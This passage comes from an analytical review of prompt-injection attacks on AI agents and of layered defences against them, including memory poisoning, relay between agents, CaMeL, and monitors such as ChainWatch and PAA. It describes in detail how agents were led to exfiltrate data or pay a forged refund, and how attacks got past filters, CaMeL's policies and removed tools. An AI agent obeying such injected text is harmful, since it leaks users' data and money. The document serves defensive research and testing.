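Here p₁ is the share of attempts that pass the first stage, p₂ is the share of those that also pass the second, and so on. Because each rate counts only the attempts that reached its stage, the formula is always correct. If a defender cuts one rate from 100% to 10% and the other rates stay the same, the attack becomes one-tenth as likely to succeed.

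A check may catch a smaller share of attacks when it only sees those that got past an earlier one. Suppose a company receives 100 injections, 90 crude and 10 skilful, and its filter catches the 90 crude ones. When tested alone, a second check caught the same 90. Multiplying the two 10% pass rates predicts that one injection will get past both, but all ten skilful ones do, because the second check misses every attack that the filter misses.

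A defender can measure each defence separately and multiply the results only if the defences fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, multiplies estimated bypass rates for four layers, but acknowledges that three of them rely on interpreting the meaning of text, so an attack that gets past one may get past the others.

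*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 560 proposed agent actions that a safe system should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Judges from different companies were not clearly more independent. Pairing a judge with a layer of 174 fixed text patterns worked better. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the patterns and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

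Different kinds of check therefore seem to combine better than two of the same kind. However, nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them. The pattern layer missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas its patterns were not written for, such as cloud services. Yang's layers all inspect the same proposed action, so the results cover several checks at one stage and don't show how checks at successive stages combine.

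### Following a marker through two agents

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked injections from stage to stage. Each injected text contained a unique random string, and software recorded how far the string got in 950 runs with five models in March and April 2026. In the relay test, one agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary in shared memory. A second agent read the summary and sent a report. Wang named the four stages exposed, persisted, relayed and executed.

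| Model | Exposed: first agent receives the marker | Persisted: marker saved in memory | Relayed: second agent reads it | Executed: marker in an outgoing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For GPT-5-mini, the formula gives

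20/20 × 3/20 × 3/3 × 3/3 = 15%

Every injection that failed was stopped at the memory write. A tester who knew only the final figure of 15% could not have told whether the first agent had dropped the injections or the second had refused them, and might have strengthened the wrong agent.

Only three markers reached the later stages, though, which is too few to show that those stages filter nothing. If the second agent had refused half of all injections, three out of three would still have got through one time in eight. The 15% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5% to 36%. Two of the stages were almost certain to succeed, because the first agent had to open the page to do its task and the second had to read the memory. The test in effect measured what the first agent wrote down and what the second did with it.

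Both Claude models left the marker out of all 40 summaries. Wang concludes that developers should put a model like these wherever agents write to shared memory, since it would protect every agent that reads the memory later. The experiment doesn't show why the marker disappeared. The count would be the same whether the models recognised an attack or left the passage out because it was irrelevant.

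In a small follow-up with PDF files, GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it. The marker reached the outgoing report in two of three runs, so Wang suggests that Claude filters what it writes but not what it reads. But in another test, the injection was in memory before the agent started, and Claude Haiku read it 20 times without passing it on. Three runs are too few to outweigh that result. The marker would also count as "executed" even in an ordinary report to the right person, and Wang describes checking only the earlier text runs by hand for false positives.

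### The same model by another route

DeepSeek's results are the clearest evidence against relying on a single stage. DeepSeek obeyed the injection in none of 24 runs, spread over 17 days, when the injection was already in memory, but in all 8 runs when it arrived in the response to a web or database request. A company that tested only the memory route would have concluded that the model was safe.

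Wang tentatively suggests that DeepSeek gives less weight to stored memories than to fresh tool results. The relay test makes this doubtful, because the second DeepSeek agent also read the injection from memory and the attack succeeded every time. The injection's wording may have mattered more than where the model read it. A model's pass rate applies only to the route tested, so the company can't assume it holds for another.

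Wang also tried four defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek:

- a keyword filter on memory writes
- a second model that checks the agent's outgoing queries
- spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted
- all three together

In the relay and tool-response tests, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against each of these defences. Wang attributes this to "surface mismatch", meaning that each defence monitored a different channel from the one the attack used. This explanation fits the query checker well, since it inspected what the agent sent out while the injection was coming in. It fits the other two less well. In the relay test, the first agent wrote the injection to memory itself, where the keyword filter should have scanned it. Spotlighting, as the paper describes the set-up, marked tool results, which is where the injection arrived. These two defences may have covered the right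 text and still failed to stop the attack.

In the PDF tests, the keyword filter stopped the attack in all six DeepSeek runs, while the attack always succeeded without it. This supports the idea of blocking the attack at the memory write, but the contrast with the relay test means that the filter's success can't depend on its position alone.

The study used only one kind of task, summarising a document and emailing the result. It used plainly worded injections and ran each combination 3 to 36 times. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and newer models have replaced all five models tested at the frontier. The figures support measuring stages separately more strongly than they support choosing a particular model in December 2026.

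### A closer look at memory

The closest later test, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), covers 29 hosted models in October 2026. A document disguised as a compliance rule contained an instruction for the agent to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. In the first of four sessions, the user asked the agent to find such rules and save them. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked for a draft of a status email in the fourth. Leong recorded separately whether the agent stored the address and whether it later sent anything there.

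Some newer Claude models again stopped the attack at the memory write. Opus 4.5 saved nothing in 10 runs. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 stored the address in a combined 7 of 30 runs, each time as part of a security warning. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which had kept every marker out of memory in Wang's relay test, stored the address in 31 of 40 runs. In this test the user had asked the agent to save rules, so the injection looked like part of the task. Whether a model stopped the attack at the memory write depended on the task as well as the model.

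GPT-5.4 seemed to show the reverse pattern, storing the attacker's address in all 40 runs but never sending an email to it. However, the user had asked only for a draft, and GPT-5.4 sent no emails to anyone. When Leong supplied the content in a follow-up and asked GPT-5.4 to send the email, it included the attacker's address in all 20 runs. A pass rate of zero at the final stage can therefore mean that the test gave the model no reason to act, rather than that the model blocked the attack.

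What the agent stored also affected the outcome. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent sent data to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where it had stored a plain forwarding instruction. It did not do so in any of the other 23 runs, where it had stored a warning, a note to verify the address, or nothing that named the address. The memory write can therefore change an instruction as well as pass it on or block it, which a simple count of stored addresses would not show.

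Six months earlier, in April 2026, Leong tested six defences on nine publicly downloadable models. Leong chose these models because they stored the instruction and mostly acted on it.

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two filters on the user's message | Never saw the attack, which was in a retrieved document |
| Two filters on retrieved documents | Saw the document every time and never flagged it |
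| Security rules in the system prompt | Protected no model whose vulnerability could be reproduced |
| Removing the tool that recalls memories | Stopped the attack on eight of nine models |

Moving the filter to the right place fixes the failure in the first row, but the failure in the second row requires a better filter. Three frontier models used as judges each recognised the malicious document in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents, but every trial used the same malicious document. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a detector based on ChatGPT caught 85% of malicious memories phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as descriptions, so even a capable detector may fail when the wording changes.

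Removing the recall tool was the only defence that worked consistently, but it failed on the third premise. In further tests on Amazon's cloud service, three models bypassed it by rereading the malicious document instead of recalling the memory. The attack succeeded in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs on these models.

GPT-5.1 did the same in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong also removed its document search, the attack failed in all 285 runs. It also failed in all 210 runs where the recall tool was available but returned nothing, because GPT-5.1 didn't go back to the documents. A bug in the test software affected what these runs had saved, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the logs record which tool supplied the instruction each time.

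The product formula describes a single route. If an attack can reach the final action through either memory or document search, blocking one leaves the other's pass rate unchanged. The defender has to block every route or a stage that all of them share. These agents' tools were simulated and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious, so the tests can indicate how defences fail but not how often real attacks succeed.

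### What defences exist at each stage

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 21 classes of defence and assigned them to the promptware stages. They distinguished defences that prevent a step, those that only make it less likely, and those that limit the damage afterwards. The assessments are their own judgements based on published work.

| Stage | Prevents | Makes less likely | Limits damage afterwards |
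|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Processing instructions and outside data separately | Filtering input; fixing the plan before reading outside text | None |
| Privilege escalation | None | Safety training; rewording or altering prompts; requiring several agents to agree; marking outside text; fixed input formats | None |
| Reconnaissance | None | None | None |
| Persistence | None | Separate indexes for critical documents; cleaning stored documents; user approval | Regular memory resets |
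| Command and control | None | Only defences borrowed from other stages, such as input filters | None |
| Lateral movement | None | Limiting tools to those a step needs; keeping sensitive data away from the model | Detecting text that copies itself |
| Actions on objective | Running actions in a sandbox; strict rules on tool use | Checking actions against the user's goal; user approval; monitoring behaviour; trimming the data an agent sees | Hidden markers that reveal leaked data |

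Of the 21 classes of defence, only separate processing and sandboxes purely prevent a step. Rules on tool use can prevent a step or only make it less likely, depending on how strict they are. Fifteen classes only make a step less likely. The review describes no defence whose main purpose is to prevent a step between entry and the final action, where a kill chain is supposed to offer extra chances to stop an attack. A defender who assumes the attacker will get in is left mainly with sandboxes and strict rules at the last stage.

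Brodt and colleagues rate both separate processing and sandboxes as hard to build and as seriously restricting what a product can do. They conclude that all prevention significantly reduces usability, although they also say that mild rules on tool use can reduce it only slightly. Input filters are easy to add and barely affect users, but someone has to keep updating them as attacks change. Asking for approval adds a step for the user and fails when people approve without reading.

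The review has no separate section on command and control. This gap matters less than the one at reconnaissance, because remote control requires outside content to keep reaching the agent. A defence at entry can therefore interrupt it each time new instructions arrive.

A block at the last stage can stop an attack even when the model goes along with it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes tests in which a model complied with every malicious request, but the agent software around it carried out none of them. If the tests had measured only the model's replies, every attack would have counted as a success.

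NVIDIA also lists defences for each stage and considers "hijack" the critical point. In its example of a poisoned forum comment, it lists the same defence at three stages, which is to handle forum comments and internal documents in separate calls to the model. The hijacked call would then have no internal documents to leak. The poisoned comment could stay in the database and keep hijacking the model, but the attacker could get only other forum comments.

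### Adding more defences

If no single defence is reliable, a company might use several at once. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 single defences and combinations, along with an undefended agent, on office, banking and travel tasks. The undefended agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and fixed attacks against it succeeded 13.3% of the time.

One set of four defences reduced the success of those attacks to zero. It marked outside text, neutralised suspicious passages, checked each proposed tool call and deleted anything that looked like a command. But the agent then completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Interactions between the defences caused 30 of the 38 failures. In a related combination, the defence that marks outside text added a string of symbols after the file number "3", and the agent then couldn't find the file.

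With a simpler pair of defences, which put markers around outside text and restricted the available tools, 0.4% of the fixed attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each complete set of defences, the success rate rose to 8% against both the pair and the set of four. The earlier rate of zero was due more to the agent being able to do hardly anything than to its security.

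Chen and colleagues repaired some of the handoffs between the four defences so that each received the information it needed. This raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still never succeeded. A defence can lower the attacker's pass rate by also stopping the user's work, and the product formula has no term for this interference.

### Limiting what outside text can cause

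Filters try to recognise malicious text. A different approach lets the text in but limits what it can influence. CaMeL, a design from 2025, is the best-known example, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces it to Willison's earlier idea of using two models. It works in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take.
2. A second, quarantined model reads outside text and extracts information from it. It has no tools.
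3. The software stores each extracted value with a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against security policies.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be emailed to a colleague, and the notes contain an injected instruction to email them to a stranger. The privileged model never receives the notes, so the injection can't add a second email to its program. The injection can still distort the summary. If the program takes an address from the notes, the injection can also change that address, and the policies have to catch the change.

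CaMeL is hard to place in a kill chain. Brodt and colleagues put it under initial access, but the attacker's text still enters the system and may fool the quarantined model. NVIDIA lists it under hijack, among ways of training models to resist injections, but its protection comes from the software and requires no such training. CaMeL removes the dependence between two stages, because a fooled model can no longer choose the next action. For attacks that need a new action, the pass rate between those stages becomes zero, however the attacker words the text.

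In tests by Chen and colleagues, CaMeL completed only 30% of ordinary tasks and used 4.86 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Across 240 attacked runs, it made no tool calls that could change anything, while the agent with the simpler pair of defences made such calls in 47.9% of runs. But this measure also counts changes the user had asked for, so CaMeL made none partly because it left tasks unfinished.

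The third premise is also a problem when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents individually with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the applicant database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The attack succeeded at this handoff even though each agent had followed its own rules.

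Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two figures are too close to show much, but the Slack example shows that there is a real difference. The fix made agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. The 30% that Chen and colleagues measured with Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore understate what newer models could do.

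CaMeL also depends heavily on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 injections of one type succeeded when CaMeL was rerun with its policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but could complete far fewer tasks. Without the checks, an attacker could also get around the separation of the two models. When a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, which let the attacker choose actions again.

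Attacks can also succeed when the policies work as intended. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has changed the account number, the payment is still the action the user requested. One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment of this kind, and CaMeL's designers consider such cases outside its scope.

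## Using the sequence to detect and test for attacks

A defender who can't block every route may still notice an attack before it does damage. Listing files, reading one and sending an email can each look normal, and only their order may reveal the attack. Narayan and colleagues designed ChainWatch around this idea.

### How ChainWatch would read a session

ChainWatch would sit between an agent and the servers that provide its tools, where it could monitor every call and response. It would turn each call into 20 numbers in five groups.

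| Group | Numbers | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool category | 5 | Whether the call reads, writes, runs a program, uses the network or changes a configuration |
| Sensitivity | 1 | How dangerous the call's contents look, with passwords scoring higher than file paths |
| Data flow | 4 | Whether data comes from an earlier call or crosses from one server to another |
| Timing | 3 | How fast the calls come and how old the session is |
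| Output | 7 | Signs of tampering in the response, such as instructions or a changed tool definition |

The hidden Markov model then assigns each call to one of the six stages, based on how well the numbers fit each stage and how likely that stage is to follow the previous one. For example, reading a file might fit either reconnaissance or escalation, but the model would rate escalation as more likely if the previous call had looked like an injection.

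Finally, ChainWatch would apply five rules to the last ten calls:

- It warns a person if the agent reads sensitive data straight after reconnaissance.
- It warns a person if sensitive data flows through two or more servers.
- It warns a person if the session jumps ahead by two or more stages.
- It blocks a network call that carries data from a late-stage read within the previous five calls.
- It blocks a change to a configuration at the fourth stage or later.

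### Five attacks traced by hand

Narayan and colleagues applied ChainWatch on paper to five attacks from published research, choosing the feature values and stage labels themselves. ChainWatch has no measured results, either alone or compared with checks that examine one call at a time.

| Attack | Stages assigned | Rules the authors list |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer to an attacker | 1, 2, 4, 6 | Stage jump; data sent out |
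| Theft of private code from GitHub | 1, 3, 4, 6 | Data sent out |
| Redirected WhatsApp messages | 2, 2, 3, 6 | Stage jump |
| Spread from one coding agent to another | 1, 3, 5 | Configuration change |
| Theft of passwords and keys | 1, 4, 4, 6 | Sensitive read after reconnaissance; data sent out |

The exercise is circular, even though nobody generated these attacks from the six stages. Three of the five attacks come from the same sources that Narayan and colleagues used to draw up the chain, and nobody else checked the labels.

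They also applied the rules inconsistently. All five attacks contain a jump of at least two stages, so the jump rule should give a warning for each, but they list it for only two. In the WhatsApp case they list no other rule, yet they report a critical alert, and the jump rule gives only warnings. The rule is also odd for a model of attackers who follow stages, because an attack that went through all six in order would never trigger it.

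Narayan and colleagues conclude that all five attacks would pass existing call-by-call checks, but they didn't test this. Two of the attacks give reason to doubt it. In the GitHub attack, ChainWatch relies on spotting instructions in a tool's response, which a check on that single response could also do. In the WhatsApp attack, the server changes a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and Narayan and colleagues say that an existing defence, MCPShield, detects such changes.

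False alarms could be a serious problem. In the banking attack, the agent checks the balance, lists the payees, adds one and transfers money. The agent would need the same four calls to pay a new plumber, and ChainWatch would presumably block that payment too. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary office work could also trigger the rule about several servers.

### Whether the order of calls helps

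Other researchers have tested detectors on records of tool calls. They often report the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This chance is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect detector.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) evaluates detectors using 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. A detector scored 0.64 when given the tools' names and a few other surface details, but 0.92 when given the text of the calls and responses. The best detector, which scored 0.975, pooled the text of all the calls in a session and so discarded their order.

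The order of calls may still be useful for detection despite this result. The attacks mostly changed what the calls and responses contained, not which tools the agent used, so the text was bound to matter most. A detector that ignores order would have more trouble with a chain of calls that are each harmless on their own.

Zavrak also found that splitting the data randomly inflated detectors' scores. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the detector without access to the text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. Anyone who trains ChainWatch will have to keep the training and test tasks separate.

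*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports that a detector that reads tool calls in order did better than simpler ones. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.88 for one that counted tool calls and measured general features such as session length. The difference matters more when attacks are rare. If attackers hijacked 20 of 1,000 sessions, then at the settings tested the simpler detector would raise about 203 alerts, 15 of them real, while the sequence detector would raise 58, 14 of them real.

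So even the better detector would be wrong about three times out of four. Its advantage also depended on familiar tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the names, its score fell to 0.67, below the 0.83 of a detector that had never used them. Training it with some names hidden raised the score to 0.79. No detector trained on the first benchmark did better than chance on a second.

One monitor did also work on the second benchmark, and it was trained on neither. AlignmentCheck, from Meta, uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It scored 0.93 with each of the two models tested. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, between 68% and 90% of its alerts would be false, depending on the model.

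### Attacks that cross sessions

A monitor of tool calls can also miss a stage completely. The log records a memory lookup when the agent calls a tool to do it, but not when the software loads memories automatically. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that, with automatic loading, no detector limited to this log can detect the poisoned memory's arrival, and it may detect only the harmful action at the end. ChainWatch has the same limit, and its ten-call window would in any case have moved on if an attacker planted the memory a day earlier.

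*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes software that connects such events by cause instead of by stage. It gives each file a label for the chain of actions that wrote it. In one test, an agent saved a malicious instruction in a file, and a separate session later read the file and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. The label linked the two sessions, and a language model then assessed the linked records for risk. This test was one of only two case studies, so it can't show how often the software would raise false alarms.

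### A refund that looked justified

In some attacks, neither the calls nor their order looks unusual. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds for a shop. In a normal run, the agent pays two approved refunds and notes that the shop has already refunded a third order. In the attacked run, the response to the first payment includes an extra note claiming that the earlier refund for the third order bounced.

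The agent checks the order, amount and recipient against the shop's genuine records, and all match. It then pays the third refund again, for $3,612.59, and reports the payment as a problem it has fixed. The only false statement was that the first payment had failed.

The attack needed no jailbreak, since the agent's job was to pay refunds. In the promptware chain, it would have only two stages, initial access and an action on the objective. A monitor that tracked the order of calls would record the attack as one more refund after two legitimate ones.

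Liu and colleagues call this *staged prompt injection*, meaning an attack that is tailored to the user's task, works through at least two connected steps, and leaves the agent still doing its main job. The steps have no fixed names or order. In the refund case, the agent read the false claim, accepted it after checking other details, and acted on it.

### Judging an action by its sources

Their auditor, called Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), examines an action just before it takes effect. It covers messages and tool calls that would affect something outside the agent, make a lasting change or deliver a final result. PAA receives the user's task, the history so far and the proposed action, but not what happens next.

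PAA breaks the action into parts, such as the amount and the recipient, and examines where each value came from and what led the agent to choose it. Software checks that every cited passage appears in the history, and a language model judges whether the user's task justifies using the passage in that way.

In the refund case, copying an amount from a payment system's response is ordinary work, even if an attacker could have changed the response. Deciding to pay because of a claim in that response is different, since the user hadn't authorised another payment and the shop's records showed that the customer had already received one. PAA blocks the action because text from an untrusted source had a significant effect that the task didn't justify, and the text conflicted with other evidence.

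Blocking every action that depends on outside text would be useless. When Liu and colleagues tried this, it stopped 84% to 100% of the actions that should have gone ahead, because agents constantly read material that an attacker could alter.

### How well it worked

To test PAA, Liu and colleagues attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They gave a language model a record of a normal run and had it design an attack to fit that run. The agent then repeated the task with the attacker's text in place. The researchers kept 479 successful attacks and paired each with the normal run. In 417 of them, the attack took three or more steps to reach the attacker's goal.

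The pairs contain 3,112 decisions for an auditor, of which 1,140 should be blocks. *Recall* is the share of those 1,140 that the auditor blocks. The *false-block rate* is the share of the other 1,972 that it blocks by mistake. An auditor that blocked everything would score 100% on both, so neither rate is enough to judge an auditor by itself.

The main comparison was with *ARGUS* (2026), which also has no list of stages. It builds a graph of what influenced each action and checks the action against limits taken from the user's task. The table lists recall first and the false-block rate second. ARGUS gives no verdict on an agent's final messages, and the results for all decisions count these messages as allowed. The last two columns therefore cover only tool calls that both auditors can evaluate.

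| Model behind the auditor, and agent attacked | PAA, all decisions | ARGUS, all decisions | PAA, tool calls | ARGUS, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 86% / 6% | 44% / 33% | 87% / 7% | 75% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Codex | 86% / 8% | 47% / 16% | 88% / 7% | 78% / 20% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 89% / 22% | 53% / 43% | 91% / 19% | 90% / 64% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 68% / 14% | 55% / 31% | 77% / 15% | 90% / 39% |

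With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA was clearly better on both measures, though much of the gap in recall came from the final messages. On tool calls alone, the gap was about ten points. With GPT-5.5 on Codex, ARGUS caught more of the harmful tool calls but also made many more false blocks.

The test may also favour PAA. Liu and colleagues labelled an action harmful if the attacker's text caused it and it advanced the attacker's goal, and they describe PAA's rule as a stand-in for that definition. Although they fixed the labels before running any auditor, an auditor that defines harmful actions differently would be at a disadvantage.

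A block by PAA is also less likely to be correct when attacks are rare. More than a third of the decisions in the test should be blocks, far more than a company would expect. If only 20 in 1,000 were harmful and the best error rates in the table still held, PAA would block about 17 of those 20, along with 59 legitimate ones. In the harmless test runs, PAA with Claude Sonnet 5 withheld the agent's finished work 8% to 14% of the time.

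Liu and colleagues didn't test PAA against an attacker who was trying to fool it. They expect it to miss misleading text that is disguised as ordinary data if nothing else in the record contradicts that text. They also didn't compare PAA with a monitor based on stages, so the study doesn't show which approach is better. But it does show that an auditor can catch many multi-step attacks without knowing the steps in advance.

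### Planning tests by stage

A list of stages may be more useful before an attack than during one. A team could use the promptware chain as a checklist so that it remembers to test whether an attack can persist in memory and spread to other users. The team could also record where each attempt stopped, as Wang did with markers.

A test plan can cover every stage and still miss attacks. One successful test of persistence would count as covering that stage, even if the agent had three other ways to store text. DeepSeek resisted an injection already in memory but followed it in a tool's response, and a plan based only on stages wouldn't require testing both.

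Liu and colleagues instead planned their attacks by combining seven goals, such as exposing data or changing who has access, with six places where an attacker's text could enter, such as a file or a tool's description. Their software gave priority to whichever of the 42 combinations it had used least. The final set of attacks includes every goal and every place of entry.

Even so, a list of stages would have revealed some gaps. None of the seven goals is to spread to other users. The attacker also couldn't change anything once a run had begun, which rules out command and control. Combining a grid of goals and entry points with a list of stages therefore works better than using either alone.

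Neither plan covers how to word the attacks. Benchmark attacks rarely contain obfuscation, and a team could also test every stage in plain English without ever trying a disguised request. McHugh suggests keeping the attacker's aim fixed and changing one component at a time. If an attack works in German but fails in English, for instance, the tester knows the language made the difference.

Testing a detector also requires harmless sessions, including some that resemble attacks. The simpler detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those meant to be hard to tell from attacks. A company that tested only on the ordinary ones would badly underestimate its false alarms.

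### Reporting incidents in the same terms

Security teams need common terms so that others can recognise an attack from their reports. Stage names alone aren't enough, because some, such as "privilege escalation", mean different things in different chains.

McHugh proposes a record with a field for each of the seven components and another for whether the text stayed in the system. Where one aim depends on another, the analyst lists them in order. The record can show the sequence of one incident without implying that other attacks follow it. McHugh wants teams to exchange these records through STIX, a standard for sharing threat information, and to use terms from MITRE ATLAS.

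One of McHugh's examples is malware that appeared in June 2025 and contained text meant to persuade an AI system analysing the file that the file was harmless. The text failed to persuade the models that the security company Check Point tried. Under the promptware stages, this attack would look much like the refund attack, because in both, text enters a system and is meant to produce one final effect, perhaps after a weak jailbreak attempt. McHugh's fields would show that the malware targeted a security analyst's tool, while the refund attack targeted a shop's money.

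Different analysts may not fill in the fields the same way. McHugh expects them to disagree about where one aim ends and another begins, but has not yet measured how often they do.

Stages can also help organise an investigation after an ordinary break-in. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model assembles suspicious events into a report arranged by attack stage, using the stages already confirmed to interpret later evidence. This can make a long attack easier to follow, but an early mistake could lead the model to treat an unrelated event as the next step. To limit this risk, the tool admits only events it has rated highly suspicious.

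### What official guidance says

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the main joint guidance on agents, doesn't use attack stages. Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. They include the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA announced the guidance on 30 April 2026, and CISA announced it a day later.

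The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Most of their advice is organised by stages in the system's life, from design and development to deployment and operation. They mention "multi-step attacks" only in passing, as one result of connecting many components.

Some of the agencies' examples do describe a sequence. In one, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool, uses permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. But the agencies use this example to explain weak permissions and poor separation between agents, not to present a pattern that other attacks will follow.

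For planning, they recommend MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists but warn that these may miss threats specific to agents. They also ask governments and companies to develop shared threat taxonomies. To investigate incidents, they suggest Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the system as a whole. They argue that security problems with agents often come from how the parts interact rather than from a single flaw. An analyst who only matched events to stages could miss these interactions.

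Their advice on monitoring is closer to PAA than to ChainWatch. They recommend comparing an agent's current goals with its approved ones before it acts, and recording which tools it used and what information it retrieved. They also want people to approve actions where a mistake would be serious. In July, ASD (2026) repeated the call for live monitoring and logs, and added that operators may need a way to stop an agent while it is running.

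A log of an agent's actions may not be enough to reveal an attack. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool and gets a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. An investigator would also need to know what the agent had read before it approved the payments.
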